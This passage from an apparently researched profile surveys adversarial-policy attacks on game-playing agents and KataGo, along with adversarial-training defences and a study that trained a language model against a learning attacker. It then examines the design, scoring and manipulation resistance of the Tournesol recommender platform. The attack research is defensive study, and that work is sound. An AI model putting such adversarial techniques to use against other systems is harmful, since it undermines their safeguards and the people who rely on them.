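In Laser Tag, where players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam, an agent trained against 80 opponents held out almost twice as long as one trained by self-play. This defence took about 80 times as much computing power, and adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. In Simple Push, a game about reaching a hidden target, training against two opponents was enough, and adding more brought no clear benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. This could help explain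 why Volodin's five adversaries were not enough in a game with complex bodies, though the two projects also used different training methods.

Go is a harder test. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes adversarial policies that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs easily beat these policies. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to protect KataGo by training it on positions from this attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 19% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won 91% of games with only a slight change of strategy.

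Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and the defender, much as Volodin had done. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page about the experiment, the defending program was still vulnerable after nine rounds, but more search during play helped greatly against one attack. A new attacker won 81% of games when the program used a small amount of search to choose its moves, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much.

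Newer work supports Volodin's decision to keep a normal opponent in training. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), an agent trained by self-play got worse against random opponents, but its results against its training partner didn't show the decline. Using random opponents in 20% of games prevented the collapse. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), adversaries trained in an alternating arms race lost tactics that had worked earlier, and self-play produced stronger adversaries.

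Other defences work under narrower conditions. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL is effective when a single agent faces a single adversary in a zero-sum game and the defender has prior knowledge. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training a model against an attacker that is also learning made the model more resistant to attacks not used in training.

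Testing has also become more demanding. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that attack settings that work against one defence often fail against another. Its experiments therefore used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier work had used, for example, 30, 50 or 216. The mean and median were misleading in these experiments because they favoured an agent that sometimes failed completely over one that avoided such failures.

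## What was Volodin's part in starting Tournesol?

Volodin helped build the first version of Tournesol and co-wrote the white paper that describes it. They list themselves as a co-founder on their CV, but no second source for that title was found. Other records are consistent with the work on the CV, but they don't show which parts of the code or the scoring method were Volodin's.

### What Tournesol set out to do

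Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) begin the project's white paper, *Tournesol*, by discussing the influence of recommender systems. They cite an estimate that recommendations led to 70% of the billion hours of video people watched on YouTube each day in 2019. Such systems learn from data that almost anyone can produce, so an attacker who supplies enough misleading data can steer them. Hoang and colleagues conclude that safe algorithms need a large, secure database of human judgments. Tournesol collects these judgments by asking people which videos should be widely recommended.

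The idea grew out of a group at EPFL that wanted algorithms to be "robustly beneficial". The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, written mainly by Hoang, El-Mhamdi and Louis Faucon, describes the aim as making algorithms do what people would really want. It lists many obstacles, including biased data, deliberate attacks and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. A robustly beneficial recommender system would have to serve people well despite these obstacles.

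This is why Tournesol does not simply record what people watch. Someone may click on an angry video and still wish they saw fewer of them. Hoang and colleagues call such wishes "volitions", meaning what people would prefer to prefer. The platform also recorded response times and slider movements, which they hoped would help separate considered judgments from hasty ones.

Hoang also thought that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence within about ten years, according to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from early 2021. The post expresses less confidence in this but argues that the database would be useful anyway, for testing methods that teach human values to AI. One commenter objected that YouTube was not trying to build general intelligence, so a company that was trying would probably get there first.

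### Who founded it?

In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said that he and "a few friends" spent a year developing the platform in their spare time, then created the non-profit Tournesol Association in April 2021. Hoang is the only co-founder the article names.

Volodin's dates in the EPFL Alumni CV, June 2020 to May 2021, fit this account. The white paper lists Volodin fourth of 16 authors. The order isn't alphabetical, so an early place may reflect a larger contribution. Volodin's affiliation is the Tournesol Association, but 14 of the other authors share that affiliation, so it isn't evidence that Volodin founded the association.

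The public code repository does not settle the question either, because some of the early development happened before it existed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 23 March 2021, but the Tournesol site was already accepting contributions by then. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* mentions a launch "last month", and other posts were linking to it by 25 February. The association's founding documents would be better evidence of who founded it.

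### What Volodin says they built

Besides the backend, machine learning and server work, Volodin claims to have done parts of the interface, the algorithm design and the data analysis. The CV and the white paper both mention Django for the backend, React for the interface, TensorFlow for machine learning and Munin for monitoring servers. Volodin evidently knew the system well, though many others on the team could have too.

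The most specific claim about the algorithm concerns "online updates via Golden Ratio Search". This search finds the lowest point of a curve with a single valley. It starts with an interval that contains the lowest point, compares the curve's height at two points inside it, and cuts off the end next to the higher one. Each round keeps about 62% of the interval, so ten rounds narrow it to less than 1% of its original length.

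The method suits Tournesol because the platform calculates scores by minimizing a loss. If every other score stays fixed, the loss curve for one person's score on one video has this shape. The platform could therefore adjust that score after a new comparison without recalculating everything. The white paper doesn't describe such updates, but the repository has the label "golden-ratio-optimization", which supports the claim that the project used the method.

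### From a slider to a score

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better, and by how much. Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use rating scales differently. A mathematics video with demanding viewers might get a lower reliability score than a less reliable video with lenient ones. Comparing two videos reduces this problem because the same person judges both.

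On Tournesol, contributors place a slider between two videos. A value of 0 means that the left video is far better, 50 that the two are about equal, and 100 that the right one is far better. The only question shown by default is which video should be recommended more widely. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
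- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks, meaning that the video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers
- entertaining and relaxing

The algorithm treats each criterion separately. It first converts the slider position into a number r = (slider − 50)/50, which runs from −1 to 1. It then looks for two kinds of score at once: θ_nv, which is contributor n's score for video v, and ρ_v, the global score that everyone sees. The best scores are those that minimize

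Loss = Σ ln(1 + exp(r(θ_na − θ_nb))) + λ Σ w_nv |θ_nv − ρ_v| + νλ Σ ρ_v²

where a is the left video and b is the right one. The logarithm comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings, and it is small when a contributor's scores agree with their comparisons. The part with λ draws each contributor's scores and the global scores together. The part with ν pulls global scores towards zero, so a video needs support from contributors to move far from it.

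The weight w_nv is R/(3 + R), where R is the number of times the contributor has compared that video with others. One comparison gives a quarter of the maximum influence, three give half, and nine give three quarters. Contributors therefore gain influence on a video by comparing it more often, but no one can exceed the maximum.

Suppose that someone compares two videos that nobody else has rated, and sets the slider to 10. Then r = −0.8. If the two videos had equal scores, the logarithm would be 0.69. It falls to 0.37 if the left video is one point ahead and rises to 1.17 if it is one point behind, so minimizing the loss puts the left video ahead, as it should. (The white paper's description of the Bradley-Terry model has the sign the other way round, with r = 1 meaning that the first video is better. Used with this formula, that would reverse the ranking.)

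With the 2021 settings, λ = ν = 1, and leaving aside an optional rating of the contributor's confidence, different slider positions give these results:

| Slider | r | Left video's lead in the contributor's own scores | Global scores, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 and −0.05 |
| 10 | −0.8 | 0.99 | 0.125 and −0.125 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.10 | 0.125 and −0.125 |

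Moving the slider from 10 to 0 changes the contributor's own scores but not the global ones. A contributor's pull on a global score depends on their weight, not on how far their own score is from it. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force".

They acknowledge a weakness in this example. When a contributor judges two videos to be equal (r = 0), the logarithm is the same for every pair of scores, so the algorithm ignores the comparison. The contributor therefore cannot bring the two scores closer together, even if earlier ratings put one video far ahead.

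### How the settings change the ranking

Volodin also says he did the part of the data analysis shown in Figure 8 of the white paper. The figure plots how the ranking of videos changes with λ and with the product νλ. The rankings were sensitive to both, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to large differences in how often people had rated each video.

A video's global score cannot exceed the sum of its contributors' weights for that video divided by 2ν. With ν = 1, a single devoted fan can raise a video's score to at most 0.5, while 20 people who each make one comparison can raise it to at most 2.5. Doubling ν halves both limits. The choice of ν therefore affects whether a video with a few enthusiastic supporters can outrank one that many people mildly prefer, and it mattered in 2021 because the data were sparse.

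With enough contributors, the effect of ν disappears and each global score becomes the median of the contributors' scores. The effect of λ also fades as each person makes more comparisons. Hoang and colleagues called for more research on which settings would be safe and ethical.

### Could people manipulate the scores?

In the CV, Volodin describes the algorithms as "resilient against <51% attacks". The median partly supports this, because a minority of attackers cannot push it beyond the range of honest scores, though they can still move it within that range. If 49 of 100 contributors are attackers who all give a video an extremely high score, the median rises to about the highest honest score.

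The relevant share is also measured among the people who rated a particular video, not among all users. Five fake accounts could outvote four honest contributors on an obscure video while making up a tiny fraction of the platform's users. The CV's figure is therefore best read as describing the ideal case, in which each video has many contributors.

Honest contributors can also have a reason to exaggerate. A system is strategyproof if participants do best by reporting their true preferences. In the example above, someone who slightly prefers the left video would honestly set the slider to 40, but could promote that video more by setting it to 10, which makes its global score two and a half times as high.

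Hoang and colleagues write that an existing strategyproofness theorem "does not quite apply" to Tournesol. Its assumptions about the loss function do not hold there, and it covers people who score each item separately, whereas each comparison on Tournesol links two scores. They still expect "a reasonable amount" of strategyproofness and Byzantine resilience because each contributor's influence is limited, but they leave the extent to future research. Their position is more cautious than the one in Volodin's CV.

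None of these protections works if one person can open thousands of accounts. Tournesol therefore counted a contributor's comparisons towards the global scores only after verifying the contributor, usually through an email address from a trusted domain such as EPFL's or the World Health Organization's. Gmail addresses did not qualify. Unverified users still received personal scores and recommendations.

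Hoang and colleagues call this solution "highly imperfect" because it could let some fake accounts through and shut out most potential contributors. To address this, they proposed vouching, in which users confirm that another account belongs to a real person with no other account. In 2021 they were still looking for a way to do this that attackers could not exploit.

### Whose judgments are they?

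By Volodin's count, Tournesol collected 50,000 comparisons from about 2,000 people, 500 of them affiliated with research institutions. No second source for these figures was found, and his CV gives no date for them. It's also unclear whether judging one pair of videos on several criteria counts as one comparison or several.

A few contributors supplied most of the ratings, according to the white paper. Hoang and colleagues also expected young men interested in technology to be overrepresented, and the email rule favoured people at universities and other institutions. Even if the scores resist attack, they may still reflect a narrow group's idea of what everyone should watch.

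They suggested giving more voting power to members of underrepresented communities and, on subjects such as vaccination, to experts. Both ideas would depend on personal information that contributors provide, and would give them a reason to lie about it. Hoang told VentureBeat that the main limitation was a lack of data, and that persuading large companies to use the scores would be a huge challenge.

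Contributors also used the slider differently. One stayed close to the middle while another often chose extreme values, even though they rated similar videos. The 2021 algorithm treated this as a difference of opinion.

### Tournesol after Volodin

Volodin writes in the CV that the project "is with a bigger team now". VentureBeat reports that two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, contributed to the code. By late 2022 the scoring had become a sequence of four steps:

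1. Assign voting rights, using trusted email domains and an algorithm that spreads trust from one account to another.
2. Turn each contributor's comparisons into scores with a generalized Bradley-Terry model. In such a model, a slider left in the middle is evidence that two videos are about equally good.
3. Adjust the contributors' scales so that their scores are comparable.
4. Combine the scores into global ones with a method that limits the effect of manipulation.

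These steps address several problems identified in the white paper, including vouching, neutral comparisons and different rating styles. Solidago, an open-source Python package, implements the generalized model.

Tournesol kept the broad design of 2021, with its pairwise comparisons, trusted email domains, individual scores and a robust way of combining them. But a team created that design, and separate steps later replaced the single loss function that had produced all the scores together. In March 2025 the Ecosyste.ms entry still included Django, React and golden-ratio optimization among the repository's labels. This is weak evidence that anything Volodin wrote is still in use, because labels can remain after the code they describe has been removed.

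Tournesol was still active in February 2025, when RepositoryStats' *tournesol-app / tournesol* listed 1,616 sets of code changes, the latest four days old. Its Firefox extension has few users. The browser's add-on store showed 1,916 in October 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026, a fall of 11%. These figures exclude Chrome users and don't show how many people contribute comparisons.

Researchers still cite the white paper, which Volodin co-wrote. For example, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* cited it in 2025.

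Volodin has published little about recommender systems as sole author. Their writing on the subject includes the warning in their master's thesis and their CV's summary of Tournesol's purpose, "Better recommendations on YouTube". Searches found no interview or essay in which Volodin explains their views at greater length.
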